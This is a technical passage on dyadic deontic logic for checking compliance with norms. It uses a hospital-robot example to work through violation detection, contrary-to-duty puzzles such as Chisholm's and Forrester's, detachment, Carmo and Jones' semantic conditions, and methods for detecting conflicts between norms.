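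It is tempting to run both patterns backwards. If having no ticket on the metro is a violation, surely there was an obligation to have one, and the converse of violation detection, from O(B|A ∧ ¬B) to O(B|A), seems to express this. Parent and van der Torre show what goes wrong. Let m stand for travelling by metro and t for buying a ticket:

1. O(t|m): if you travel by metro, you must buy a ticket.
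2. O(t|m ∧ ¬t), by violation detection.
3. O(t|(t ∨ m) ∧ ¬t), because "you travel or buy a ticket, and you don't buy a ticket" is equivalent to "you travel and don't buy a ticket".
4. O(t|t ∨ m), by the converse pattern.

So if you travel by metro or buy a ticket, you must buy a ticket. Somebody who buys a ticket and stays at home then counts as having fulfilled an obligation that did not exist. Dropping the converse pattern alone does not prevent this conditional obligation in Åqvist's systems, because it also follows in E from line 1, identity and Sh. The obligation never leads to a false report of a violation, since the only way to break it is to travel without a ticket, but it does make a record of compliance inaccurate.

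The converse of compliance detection, which infers O(B|A) from O(B|A ∧ B), fails more seriously. Suppose the hospital writes the announcement norm as O(w ∧ a|w), meaning that if the robot enters the ward, it ought to make an announced entry. Compliance detection gives O(w ∧ a|w ∧ a), and the converse pattern then gives O(w ∧ a|⊤), an unconditional duty to enter the ward and announce it. Parent and van der Torre make the same point with a murderer who ought to kill gently if he kills at all. In a logic with identity, O(B|B) holds for every B, so the converse pattern would make everything obligatory.

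Explicit norms have drawbacks too. If an obligation remains in force after it is violated, its logical consequences cannot all be obligatory. "The robot is not in the ward" implies "the robot is not in the ward or it blocks the fire exit". If the second were also obligatory, a robot already in the ward could comply only by blocking the exit. Parent and van der Torre prove that no operation can keep every obligation when facts are added, extend each obligation to its logical consequences, and still derive each unviolated obligation from norms whose output is consistent with the facts. They give up the second property, which also removes the double charge against Ann.

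Their framework keeps every obligation when facts are added, so the emergency false alarm returns. Given e and w, the ward norm still yields ¬w, and the checker reports a violation. Violation detection only requires an obligation to stay in force when the agent breaks it. A designer who wants exceptions has to add rules for overriding norms.

### Violation constants

In the 1950s, the American logician Alan Ross Anderson found a way to record violations without a separate obligation operator. He added a constant V, which can be read as "a violation has occurred", and defined "p is obligatory" as □(¬p → V), which means that, necessarily, if p is false, there is a violation. The ward norm becomes □(w → V). When the record contains w, the checker derives V. It does not matter that w is already among the facts, because deriving V only records the violation and does not require the robot to do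 the impossible.

The device has been popular in computer science. Meyer's dynamic deontic logic, as Broersen and colleagues describe it in *Deontic Logic*, treats an action as forbidden if performing it leads to a violation. The library specification, with its special proposition for overdue books, works similarly.

However, the single constant V cannot show that a silent entry is worse than an announced one, because it is true after both. V is also true in every emergency, whatever the robot does, because the ward norm gives w → V and the emergency norm gives (e ∧ ¬w) → V. If two unconditional obligations conflict, V is inevitable, which contradicts Anderson's assumption that it is avoidable.

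Giving each norm its own constant lets the checker identify which norm the robot broke. The constant for a norm "if A, then B ought to be the case" is true exactly when A is true and B is false. But the ward norm's constant is still true when the robot enters in an emergency, unless the designer writes the exception into the norm's condition.

### How serious a violation is

With separate constants, a checker can measure how badly a robot behaved by counting the norms it broke. It can also use the ranking. Van der Torre describes preferences among situations as degrees of ideality, so a lower-ranked situation departs further from the ideal. The two measures agree in ordinary situations but not in emergencies.

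| What happens | Norms broken, as written | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency, robot stays out | None | First |
| No emergency, robot enters and announces itself | Ward | Second |
| No emergency, robot enters silently | Ward, announcement | Third |
| Emergency, robot enters and announces itself | Ward | Second |
| Emergency, robot enters silently | Ward, announcement | Third |
| Emergency, robot stays out | Emergency | Third |

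By the count, a robot that rushes to an emergency with a proper announcement is no better than one that leaves the patient alone, and a silent rescue is worse than no rescue. The ranking puts the announced rescue first, with the silent rescue and no rescue tied for second.

Grades also have to be compared within a context. The announced rescue is in the second grade overall, but no emergency situation is better, so the robot did nothing wrong. It is therefore sensible to measure a violation by how far the actual situation lies below the best one in its context. By this measure, an announced entry in an emergency is no violation, and staying out is one grade below the best. On an ordinary day, an announced entry is one grade below the best and a silent entry is two grades below.

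The grades show only which of two violations is worse. Inserting a new grade between the second and the third changes the distances between the existing grades but not their order, so "two grades down" does not mean twice as bad as one grade down. A count of broken norms also depends on how the norms are written, because splitting one norm into two makes the same act count as two violations. A checker could report both the names of the broken norms and the grade, since an engineer needs the names to fix the fault and a supervisor may need the grade to decide which fault to fix first.

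### Diagnosis when the record is incomplete

Everything so far assumes that the record shows what happened. When it doesn't, the checker can still work out which norms the agent might have broken. Logicians borrowed a method for this from engineering. In Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory, a diagnosis of a faulty device is a smallest set of components whose failure, with all the others working, is consistent with the observations. "Smallest" means that no proper subset would do. One of Reiter's examples is a circuit of five gates with wrong outputs. It has three diagnoses, one consisting of a single gate and two consisting of a pair. The pairs qualify because neither contains that single gate.

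Tan and van der Torre's framework DIODE, set out in van der Torre's thesis, treats norms as the components and violations as the faults. Suppose the hospital has restricted the ward norm to days without an emergency. The log shows that the robot entered the ward, but nothing else about that night has survived. A nurse is certain that she did not hear both an alarm and the robot's announcement, though she can't remember which was missing. There are then three possibilities:

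- There was no emergency and the robot announced itself, so it broke the ward norm.
- There was an emergency and the robot was silent, so it broke the announcement norm.
- There was no emergency and the robot was silent, so it broke both.

The smallest sets are the ward norm alone and the announcement norm alone. The checker can prove that the robot broke at least one of these norms, but it can't prove a violation of either one specifically.

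Preferring the smallest sets amounts to the principle "innocent until proven guilty". Van der Torre stresses that this principle is an assumption about law and not part of deontic logic. Ramos and Fiadeiro rejected it for their office procedures. If a procedure doesn't specify where an invoice goes, the invoice may be filed unchecked, and a diagnosis that presumes innocence would report nothing. They therefore added an "exigent" diagnosis, which finds the largest consistent set of violations. For the robot, this set contains both norms. Presuming innocence suits a decision about blame, but the exigent diagnosis seems better for a safety review before the robot goes into service.

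Strictness creates a new problem with conditional norms. Under one of Ramos and Fiadeiro's rules, if an order form goes to a supplier, a copy must go to the department store. When nobody knows whether there was an order, the strict diagnosis still lists this rule as broken. This happens because DIODE has only two values for a norm, violated and not violated, and the second covers both a fulfilled norm and one that never applied. Van der Torre's extension adds a constant for fulfilment, which is true when the norm's condition and content are both true. Silent entry then violates the announcement norm, announced entry fulfils it, and charging in the basement does neither.

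van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *Diagnosis and decision making in normative reasoning*, use the two constants to connect judging with planning. A judge looks back and separates violations from the rest, while an agent choosing what to do looks ahead and separates goals it has fulfilled from those it has not. The same list of norms can serve both.

When a checker finds a violation, its users will want to know why. Ciabattoni and colleagues define a minimal explanation as a set of norms and facts that implies the result and contains nothing superfluous. In their example from Austrian traffic law, drivers must use their lights in bad weather and in darkness, and must pay a toll on federal highways. A driver who has the lights off in bad weather violates the combined rule "lights on in bad weather or darkness". The explanation contains the two lighting norms, the bad weather and the fact that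 the lights are off, but not the toll norm. If there are several minimal explanations, the complete explanation is that at least one of them holds.

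## Duties that apply only after a violation

An agent that has broken a norm usually goes on acting, and some of its later choices are better than others. A robot that should not be in the ward can still warn the patients. Contrary-to-duty obligations are norms that apply when the agent has broken another obligation. Parent and van der Torre call O(D|C) contrary-to-duty with respect to O(B|A) if C and B cannot both be true. The announcement norm, O(a|w), is contrary-to-duty with respect to the ward norm, O(¬w|⊤), because w and ¬w cannot both be true. They call an obligation according-to-duty if its condition can hold only when the agent has kept the other obligation.

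A checker needs contrary-to-duty obligations for two purposes. Some specify the least bad way of doing what the agent ought not to do, as the announcement norm does. Others specify a repair or a sanction, such as the fine for an overdue library book. The robot can announce itself during the violation, as it goes through the door, but a repair has to come afterward.

A second agent may also have a duty to impose a sanction. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a pattern in which one agent should punish another for disobeying and should not punish it for obeying. Suppose a hospital technician ought to take the robot out of service if it enters the ward, and ought to leave it in service otherwise. The checker must determine whether the robot complied before it can determine whether the technician did.

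### Forrester's and Chisholm's puzzles

In James Forrester's gentle murderer puzzle of 1984, Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does kill Jones, he ought to do it gently. Smith kills Jones. If that obliges him to kill Jones gently, it follows in standard deontic logic that he is also obliged to kill Jones, because killing gently implies killing. This contradicts the norm that he ought not to kill Jones.

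With k for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently", the dyadic version is O(¬k|⊤), O(g|k), □(g → k) and k. All four can be true together if situations without a killing rank above those with a gentle killing, which rank above those with any other killing. The best situations overall then contain no killing, and the best situations with a killing contain a gentle one. k can also be true because the actual situation need not be among the best. *Dyadic obligations* proves consistency in system E with a smaller model of only two situations, one without a killing and a worse one with a gentle killing.

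Chisholm's 1963 puzzle has one more norm. Let h mean that a certain man goes to help his neighbours, and let t mean that he tells them he is coming.

- He ought to go: O(h|⊤).
- If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming: O(t|h).
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: O(¬t|¬h).
- He does not go: ¬h.

The following ranking makes all four sentences true.

| Grade | What happens | In symbols |
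|---|---|---|
| First | He goes and tells them | h ∧ t |
| Second | He goes without telling them | h ∧ ¬t |
| Third | He stays at home and tells them nothing | ¬h ∧ ¬t |
| Fourth | He stays at home after telling them he is coming | ¬h ∧ t |

Going without telling could also rank lower. The norms require only that going and telling rank highest and that, if he stays at home, saying nothing rank above making a false promise.

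The designer can handle longer chains of duties by adding grades. If a robot that enters silently ought at least to flash its warning light, the designer splits "enters silently" into a better grade, in which the light flashes, and a worse one, in which it does not. A logic with one operator for primary duties and another for secondary duties would need a third operator here, and a fourth for the next fallback.

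### The contradiction from detachment

The ranking shows that Chisholm's sentences are consistent, but it leaves a question open. The man is not going, so ought he to tell his neighbours that he is coming? Most people would answer that he ought not to. Deriving this answer requires detachment, the step from a conditional obligation to an obligation in force. It comes in two forms:

- **Factual detachment:** from O(B|A) and A, infer OB.
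- **Deontic detachment:** from O(B|A) and OA, infer OB.

Both seem reasonable, and so does the conjunction rule, which infers O(A ∧ B) from OA and OB. Together they produce a contradiction:

1. Oh, from O(h|⊤) by factual detachment, because ⊤ is always true.
2. Ot, from O(t|h) and line 1 by deontic detachment.
3. O¬t, from O(¬t|¬h) and ¬h by factual detachment.
4. O(t ∧ ¬t), from lines 2 and 3 by conjunction.

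Nobody can both tell and not tell, so line 4 violates the principle that "ought" implies "can". Parent and van der Torre report a consensus that the man does not face a real dilemma, because he has broken one duty and what he should do next is clear.

Giving up any of the three rules blocks line 4, at a price.

Without the conjunction rule, Ot and O¬t are both still in force, and a checker will report a violation whatever the man does. It also can't combine compatible duties. Bas van Fraassen suggested keeping the rule for obligations that can be met together. But if obligations also extend to their logical consequences, any conflict then makes everything obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion. Ot implies O(t ∨ x) for any x. This is compatible with O¬t, so the restricted rule gives O(¬t ∧ x), which implies Ox.

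Without deontic detachment, Oh and O¬t remain, and they combine into O(h ∧ ¬t), a duty to go without telling anyone, which the norms don't justify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses the same fault, known as the pragmatic oddity, in an example where you ought to keep a promise and also apologise for not keeping it. A man who hasn't yet decided can also no longer conclude that he ought to phone ahead, so he can't plan. Forrester's puzzle remains unsolved because its contradiction doesn't depend on deontic detachment. Factual detachment gives O¬k and Og, and conjunction gives a duty to kill gently without killing.

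Giving up factual detachment is the worst choice for a monitor, because a violation requires an obligation in force and the record contributes only facts. Suppose a norm says that the robot ought to announce itself if it enters, and the log records a silent entry. If the monitor cannot infer that the robot ought to have announced itself, it cannot judge whether the silence was a violation. Job van Eck described the resulting dilemma in 1982. A conditional obligation that never leads to an unconditional one is hard to take seriously, but unrestricted detachment makes consistent sets of norms inconsistent. The main answers therefore all restrict detachment in some way.

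### Ranking without factual detachment

Åqvist's systems have deontic detachment but not factual detachment. In system E, O(t|h) implies O(h → t|⊤) by the axiom Sh, and together with O(h|⊤) this gives O(t|⊤), so the man ought unconditionally to tell his neighbours. The opposite duty, O(¬t|⊤), does not follow from O(¬t|¬h) and ¬h, and it is false in the ranking above because he tells them in the best situation. Pigozzi and van der Torre consider the lack of factual detachment the main drawback of the approach.

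The basic test for violations makes up for this outside the logic. A checker that takes the man's staying at home as settled adds ¬h to the context, finds that O(¬t|¬h) is true, and treats ¬t as obligatory. This is a cautious kind of factual detachment because the condition must contain all the settled facts, not just one. The contradiction cannot arise because the checker uses either the context ⊤, in which he ought to tell, or ¬h, in which he ought not to.

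The logic does not determine when ¬h became settled, so the checker needs that information from elsewhere. It also needs the full ranking, because from the list of norms alone it cannot infer that O(¬t|¬h) still holds when it is also raining, just as it could not infer that the drawer norm still holds in emergencies.

### Input/output logic

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, is the approach described earlier that keeps norms as an explicit list of pairs. It takes the context as input and returns the obligations in force as output. Factual detachment is built in, so when the context meets a norm's condition, the norm's content goes into the output.

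Chisholm's norms become (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t). Given ¬h, the simplest kind of operation returns h, which the man has violated, and ¬t, which he can still fulfil. A monitor should report both the violation and the remaining duty, and it gets both from the same context.

The problem returns if the operation also performs deontic detachment by feeding its output back in as input. Then h triggers (h, t), and the output contains both t and ¬t. Parent and van der Torre avoid this with a chaining rule that derives the obligation h ∧ t from (⊤, h) and (h, t), but never t alone. If the man stays at home, he violates h ∧ t as well as h. Conjoining h ∧ t with ¬t can still produce a contradiction, but this does not make everything obligatory, because in their framework an obligation does not extend to its logical consequences.

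Whoever writes the norms must enter each duty separately for the checker to report which one the robot broke. If the hospital enters "keep the drawer locked and the battery charged" as a single norm, the output does not contain a separate duty to keep the drawer locked, so the checker can report only that the robot broke the combined norm.

### Indexing duties by time

Another solution is to assign a time to each obligation and each fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Daniel Rönnedal's 2018 version. For example, on Monday you promise a friend to help her on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. If you help, you ought not to apologise on Saturday, and if you don't help, you ought to. On Monday, the logic implies that you ought not to apologise on Saturday, since you ought to keep your promise. On Friday, once you have broken the promise, it implies that you ought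 to apologise, provided the duty to apologise if you don't help still holds then. The two obligations are opposites, but they are never in force at the same time.

The system allows factual detachment only if the condition has already come true or can no longer be prevented. This answers van Eck's dilemma and suits monitoring, because a log records only what has already happened.

Detaching a duty only once the violation is past or unavoidable works less well for Chisholm's own story. The man has to tell his neighbours before he sets out, when he can still go. His staying at home is then neither past nor unavoidable, so the duty not to tell them does not detach. Deontic detachment does apply, so he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does so and then stays at home, he ends up in the worst of the four situations.

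Dates also don't help when the violation and the fallback duty belong to the same moment, as in some versions of the cottage regulations, Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's rules for holiday cottages. The same problem arises for the robot if the hospital adds a norm that the robot must not make an announcement if it stays out. At the moment of entry, deontic detachment then requires silence and factual detachment requires an announcement. The encyclopedia includes a proof that sets of this form are inconsistent in a family of Rönnedal's systems.

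### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic that lets an agent's decisions settle a fact before the agent acts on them. It distinguishes what is actually fixed, given what the agents have decided, from what would be fixed whatever they decided. Each notion has its own detachment rule:

- **Actual obligation:** if O(B|A) holds, A is actually fixed, and both B and ¬B are still actually possible, then B is actually obligatory.
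- **Ideal obligation:** if O(B|A) holds, A is fixed whatever anyone decides, and both B and ¬B are possible in that wider sense, then B is ideally obligatory.

Suppose Chisholm's man has decided to stay at home but has not yet phoned his neighbours. His staying at home is actually fixed, but he can still choose whether to tell them he is coming, so he has an actual obligation not to tell them. He could have decided to go, so he has an ideal obligation to go and tell them. These obligations do not contradict each other because they use different operators. The pragmatic oddity does not arise either. Going is no longer actually possible, so he has no actual obligation to go that could combine with the obligation not to tell. The unmet ideal obligation represents the violation.

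One objection in the encyclopedia is that this makes duties too easy to escape. A man who has merely decided to stay at home can change his mind, and it still seems that he ought to go. If actual obligations are the ones that guide action, then deciding to break a duty is enough to replace it with a lesser one. This matters little for a monitor that checks a finished log, because the decision and the deed are both in the past. It is a serious problem for an agent that uses the logic to choose its own actions, because a robot that had decided to enter the ward would conclude that its only remaining duty was to announce itself.

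### Conditions that make too much obligatory

The logic has had a more technical difficulty since its first version in 1997. Its semantics uses a function that assigns to each context the propositions obligatory in it, and Carmo and Jones impose several conditions on this function.

| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| 5(b) | If two propositions agree on every situation in the context, both are obligatory there or neither is. |
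| 5(c) | If two propositions are obligatory in a context, so is their conjunction. |
| 5(d) | If B is obligatory in a narrow context, then "if the narrow context holds, B" is obligatory in any wider one. |
| 5(e) | An obligation carries over to every narrower context in which the agent can still meet it. |
| 5(f) | Whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union. |

Condition 5(d) closely resembles the axiom Sh. Condition 5(e) resembles rational monotony but is much stronger. Rational monotony preserves an obligation in a narrower context only if that context is permissible, and the context of a violation is not permissible.

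*Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016), a student paper written in 1996, gave a counterexample showing that 5(e) can conflict with the other conditions. Carmo and Jones responded in 2002 by restricting 5(c) to propositions that can be true together in the context. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) showed that this restriction was not enough, using a proof first published in 2017 that does not rely on 5(c).

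The proof works for any two propositions that can be true or false in all four combinations. Take "the robot stays out of the ward" (¬w) and "the robot blocks the fire exit" (x):

1. ¬w is obligatory in the context ⊤. This is the ward norm.
2. ¬w is obligatory given ¬w ∨ ¬x, by 5(e).
3. ¬w ∨ x is obligatory in the context ⊤, by 5(d).
4. ¬w ∨ x is obligatory given w, by 5(e), because the robot can enter and block the exit.
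5. x is obligatory given w, by 5(b), because ¬w ∨ x and x agree wherever the robot has entered.

A robot that breaks the ward norm therefore ought to block the fire exit. By the same argument, once Chisholm's man has failed to go, he ought to tell his neighbours and also ought not to tell them.

The problem comes from weakening a primary duty and then applying the weaker duty to a case in which the agent has broken the original one. Parent and van der Torre find this pattern in Forrester's puzzle too. "Do not kill" implies the weaker duty "do not kill gently". If the weaker duty still applies when Smith kills, it contradicts his duty to kill gently.

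In 2022 Carmo and Jones published a new version of their logic in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised*. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, April 2026) derives a limited form of deontic explosion in that version, using only 5(b), 5(e) and 5(f). The example is an exam graded from A down to F, on the assumption that the grade ought to be A if it is A or B, and ought to be C if it is C or D.

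1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be "A or C", by 5(b), because C is not possible in this context.
2. Given C or D, it ought to be "A or C", again by 5(b).
3. Given A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", by 5(f).
4. Given B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", by 5(e), because C is still possible.
5. Given B, C or D, it ought to be C, by 5(b).

The argument concludes that a student who can no longer get an A ought to get a C, even though a B is available. The explosion is limited because the argument has to assume that a C is better than something else. It does not make unrelated propositions obligatory, such as the blocked fire exit in the earlier proof.

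A checker would still make serious errors. Suppose the robot has four options: staying out, entering with an announcement, entering silently, and entering silently while blocking the exit. It ought to stay out rather than enter with an announcement, and if it enters silently, it ought to keep the exit clear. The same five steps then imply that if the robot enters, it ought to do so silently and keep the exit clear. The checker would therefore treat an announced entry as a violation, although the announcement norm requires the robot to announce its entry.

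Kjos-Hanssen also classified every model of the 1997 system, which consists of conditions 5(a) to 5(e), where 5(a) says that nothing impossible is obligatory and 5(c) is unrestricted. If the number of situations is finite, there are three kinds of model. The first has no obligations. The second has only trivial obligations, which the agent cannot break. The third has a single forbidden situation, and the only real obligation is to avoid it. Chisholm's norms fit none of these, because the man can stay at home in two ways, with or without telling his neighbours, and a duty to go would have to exclude both.

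Kjos-Hanssen verified all of these mathematical claims in Lean, proof-assistant software that checks each step of a proof. The conditions therefore do have these consequences, and anyone who rejects the consequences must give up at least one condition.

The 2017 paper describes two ways to avoid this problem. One is to weaken 5(e), so that an obligation carries over to a narrower context only if some of the wider context's ideal situations remain in it. Those remaining situations are then the ideal ones in the narrower context. Pigozzi and van der Torre trace this principle to Kenneth Arrow's theory of rational choice and point out that system G contains it. If the student cannot get an A, the student then ought to get a B, as in an ordinary ranking.

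The other solution keeps 5(e) but gives up 5(d), along with the idea that the consequences of an obligation are obligatory. Each context then has only one obligatory proposition, the one that describes exactly the ideal situations. The duty to stay out of the ward no longer implies a duty to "stay out or block the exit", so the proof about the fire exit cannot continue past its second line.

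## Conflicts between norms, exceptions and priorities

Chisholm's man could have kept all his norms by going to his neighbours and telling them he was coming. Under other sets of norms, an agent sometimes cannot avoid a violation. Suppose the hospital adds a quarantine norm, O(¬w|q), meaning that the robot ought not to enter the ward if it is under quarantine. When an emergency occurs in a quarantined ward, the robot violates the quarantine norm if it enters and the emergency norm if it stays out. A designer would want to know about this conflict in advance, but whether a theorem prover finds it depends on the form of the norms.

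### Opposite duties under one condition

Conflicts are easiest to find when two norms require opposite things under the same condition. Suppose one department tells the robot to enter in an emergency and another tells it to stay out. System F includes D*, which rules out opposite duties in any context that can occur, so O(w|e) and O(¬w|e) are inconsistent in F if emergencies are possible. A prover can find the conflict by testing for consistency, but the designer has to include the statement that emergencies are possible. Without it, the two norms are consistent in F and imply that emergencies are impossible. In E, which lacks D*, the norms are consistent with or without that statement, but they make everything obligatory in an emergency.

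A clash between a permission and a prohibition is a milder problem in practice, because the robot can comply by not using the permission. Santos, Zahn and colleagues report in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* that some researchers therefore reserve the word "conflict" for clashes between obligations and prohibitions. In dyadic logic, however, the clash with a permission is the more severe one, because P(w|e) is the negation of O(¬w|e), so the two contradict each other even in E.

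### Opposite duties under different conditions

The emergency norm and the quarantine norm have different conditions, so D* does not apply to them directly. Suppose the designer also states that a quarantine is permitted given an emergency, P(q|e), and that an emergency is permitted given a quarantine, P(e|q). These formulas mean that some of the best emergency situations include a quarantine, and some of the best quarantine situations include an emergency. In F, both norms and both permissions can be true together. Four situations are enough to show this:

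| Situation | Emergency? | Quarantine? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Enters |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stays out |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Enters |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Stays out |

Suppose situation 1 is strictly better than situation 4, situation 2 is strictly better than situation 3, and all other pairs are equally good. The best emergency situations are then 1 and 3, and the robot enters in both. The best quarantine situations are 2 and 4, and it stays out in both. When there is both an emergency and a quarantine, only 3 and 4 remain, and they are equally good. Entering and staying out are therefore both permitted, so a checker that uses this ranking will report no violation whichever the robot does. Nobody at the hospital decided to leave this choice to the robot, though that might be a reasonable policy.

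The ranking is smooth, so moving to F+CM does not help. It is not transitive, because situation 1 is as good as 3 and 3 is as good as 4, yet 1 is better than 4. G requires a transitive and total ranking, and there the same four statements are inconsistent:

1. O(w|e ∧ q), from O(w|e) and P(q|e) by rational monotony.
2. O(¬w|e ∧ q), from O(¬w|q) and P(e|q) by rational monotony.
3. ¬O(¬w|e ∧ q), from line 1 by D*, because P(q|e) implies that an emergency and a quarantine can occur together.

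The interval order, the weaker condition that leaves room for thresholds, also excludes this ranking.

Even in G, the contradiction depends on the two permissions. Without them, a ranking can put every situation with both an emergency and a quarantine below situations 1 and 2. Both norms are then true, and the ranking determines what the robot ought to do when both conditions hold. The result may go against one of the norms without any warning. A designer who relies on a consistency check in G would have to add such permissions for every pair of conditions that might coincide.

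### A direct test for conflicts

Researchers on multi-agent systems usually test for conflicts without ranking the norms. Two norms, O(B|A) and O(D|C), conflict if A and C can be true together but B and D cannot. An emergency and a quarantine can occur together, and the robot cannot both enter and stay out, so the test finds a conflict. It also flags the ward norm and the emergency norm, because it does not check whether one norm is meant to override the other.

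The designer has to decide whether to test B and D for compatibility alone or together with the norms' conditions. The ward norm requires ¬w and the announcement norm requires a, which are compatible. But the announcement norm's condition is w, which contradicts ¬w, so a test that includes the conditions reports a conflict. Such a test would report a conflict between every repair duty and the duty it repairs.

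Leaving out all conditions, however, misses real conflicts. Suppose that when its battery is low, the robot ought to deliver blood and also ought to deliver medicine, but a low battery allows only one trip. The two deliveries conflict only because the battery is low. Parent and van der Torre discuss the same choice as two versions of the rule for combining obligations. For a checker, the distinction used earlier for violations seems to work here too. The test should include conditions the robot did not choose, such as a low battery, and leave out those it did choose, such as its entry.

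Real norms also contain names, numbers and dates. In the method of Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, a norm specifies an agent, a role and an action with parameters. It can restrict the parameters with constraints such as X > 50, and it has times at which it becomes active and expires. Given a prohibition and an obligation or permission, the method has three steps:

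1. Look for values of the variables that make the agent, role and action of the two norms identical. Logicians call this unification.
2. Check whether the constraints of both norms can be satisfied together under those values.
3. Check whether the periods in which the norms are active overlap.

If all three steps succeed, the norms conflict, and the combined constraints describe where they do. Santos and colleagues retell an example about a rescue operation. One norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor at grid positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 5 to 45. Another prohibits deploying it where X is from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. The norms conflict at positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 15 to 40.

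This is a real conflict if the obligation requires the agent to cover every position in the range, since the agent then cannot comply with both norms. If one position is enough, it can put the sensor at X = 20 and Y = 10 without violating either. Kollingbaum and colleagues read the variables as "for all", which fits the duty to cover every position, so a designer who means "at least one" will be warned of a conflict that doesn't exist.

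### Conflicts that depend on facts about actions

Suppose the robot ought to deliver medicine to bed 4. Entering the ward is not part of the delivery norm's wording, so a program that compares only the wording of norms will find no conflict with the quarantine norm. To detect the conflict, the program also needs the fact that bed 4 is in the ward. Santos and colleagues call such conflicts indirect, whereas a program can detect direct conflicts from the norms alone. In dyadic logic, the designer can add the fact as □(d → w), where d means that the robot makes the delivery.

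*Indirect Normative Conflict*, by Silva, Braga and Zahn, describes two norms that seem to have almost nothing in common. One obliges attendees to be silent during talks, and the other allows students to ask questions during classes. They conflict because a student is an attendee, a class is a talk, and nobody can be silent and ask a question at the same time. The paper's program, OnCheckIn, stores such facts in an ontology, a structured description of the things in a domain and the relations between them. It first extends each norm to everyone it covers, so that a norm for an organisation also applies to its sub-organisations, its roles and the agents in those roles. It then compares the actions that the norms regulate.

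Some rules for detecting norm conflicts concern general and specific actions. Flying and taxiing are both ways for an aeroplane to move, so a prohibition on moving conflicts with an obligation to taxi. But an obligation to move conflicts with prohibitions on specific actions only if they cover every way of moving. An aeroplane that may not fly can still meet the obligation by taxiing.

Santos and colleagues also classify methods by when they run. Design-time methods search for conflicts before the agents start, and runtime methods search while they act. The survey describes all its detection methods as limited to conflicts between two norms, although the rule about every way of moving has to consider several prohibitions at once. Comparing norms in pairs can miss a conflict among three duties. For example, a robot that must make three deliveries by noon may have time for any two of them but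 not all three. Testing the contents of all the norms together reveals the conflict, but the number of possible sets of norms grows much faster than the number of pairs.

### Deontic explosion

Even after a conflict is found, the robot may have to work under the conflicting norms until somebody revises them. The conflict does not cancel its duty to keep its medicine drawer locked or give it a duty to block the fire exit. In E, however, opposite duties under one condition make everything obligatory under that condition, and in F every formula follows from them.

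Van Fraassen's puzzle shows why this is hard to prevent. Suppose you ought to honour your father or your mother, and you ought not to honour your mother. It seems to follow that you ought to honour your father. To derive this, we combine the two duties into "honour your father and not your mother", then weaken the result to "honour your father". So a useful logic needs both a conjunction rule and a rule for weakening obligations to their consequences.

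As the last section showed, allowing conjunction only for duties that can be met together does not prevent explosion. Explosion results from weakening one duty and then combining the result with the opposite duty, whereas the derivation about your father combines duties first and weakens the result afterwards. Van der Torre and Tan therefore divide reasoning into two phases. In the first, one may combine duties that can be met together. In the second, one may weaken the results but no longer combine them. One can then still derive that you ought to honour your father, but not that the robot ought to block the exit.

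Lou Goble restricted weakening differently in the conditional logics examined in *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas* (Straßer, 2010). In these logics, an obligation extends to its consequences only if its content is also permitted. When the robot ought to enter and ought to stay out, neither is permitted, so neither duty can be weakened, which prevents the explosion. Goble also weakened rational monotony to control when a duty carries over to a more specific condition, a solution Straßer considers suboptimal.

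A logic can also accept O(w ∧ ¬w) but block harmful inferences from it. Parent and van der Torre see arguments for and against accepting the formula. It violates the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it makes the dilemma explicit. This seems useful to a designer who is looking for conflicts.

### Exceptions and violations

The direct test flags some pairs of norms that work together exactly as intended. The cottage regulations of Prakken and Sergot contain two kinds of such pairs:

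- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

In one example, fences are banned except by the sea, and any fence that violates the ban must be white. An owner with a fence by the sea has broken no rule, but one with a white fence inland has still violated the ban and must pay any fine for having a fence, despite following the colour rule. Prakken and Sergot use this case in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* to argue against logics that avoid contradictions by letting a repair duty (making the fence white) override the duty it repairs (not having a fence). In such a logic, painting the fence white would cancel the violation.

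Always letting the more specific norm win leads to the same mistake. Suppose the second rule in the regulations is "if there is a fence, there must be a white fence". This rule is more specific than the ban, which has no condition, and it requires a fence where the ban forbids one. It would therefore override the ban whenever there is a fence.

Parent and van der Torre present a stricter rule, on which one norm overrides another only if it meets three requirements:

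- The contents of the two norms contradict each other.
- The overriding norm has a more specific condition.
- Its condition is compatible with keeping the other norm.

The last requirement separates exceptions from repair duties. A cottage can be by the sea and have no fence, but it cannot both have a fence and have no fence. Likewise, there can be an emergency while the robot stays out, so the emergency norm overrides the ward norm. The announcement norm does not override the ward norm if the hospital writes it as "if the robot enters, it ought to make an announced entry", because the robot cannot both enter and stay out. A checker that applies this rule avoids the false alarm in an emergency and still reports an announced entry as a violation when there is no emergency.

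A repair duty can still clash with an unrelated norm. Prakken and Sergot imagine the rule "if you kill, offer a cigarette first" in a code that also forbids offering cigarettes. If the rule only describes the best of the situations in which you kill, it is consistent with the ban. But if those situations should resemble the ideal ones as closely as possible, the ban still applies and conflicts with the rule. Similarly, if the hospital banned loudspeakers at night, a robot entering the ward during those hours ought to both announce itself and keep quiet. The hospital would have to specify whether the ban covers a robot that is already breaking the ward norm.

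### When an overridden norm returns

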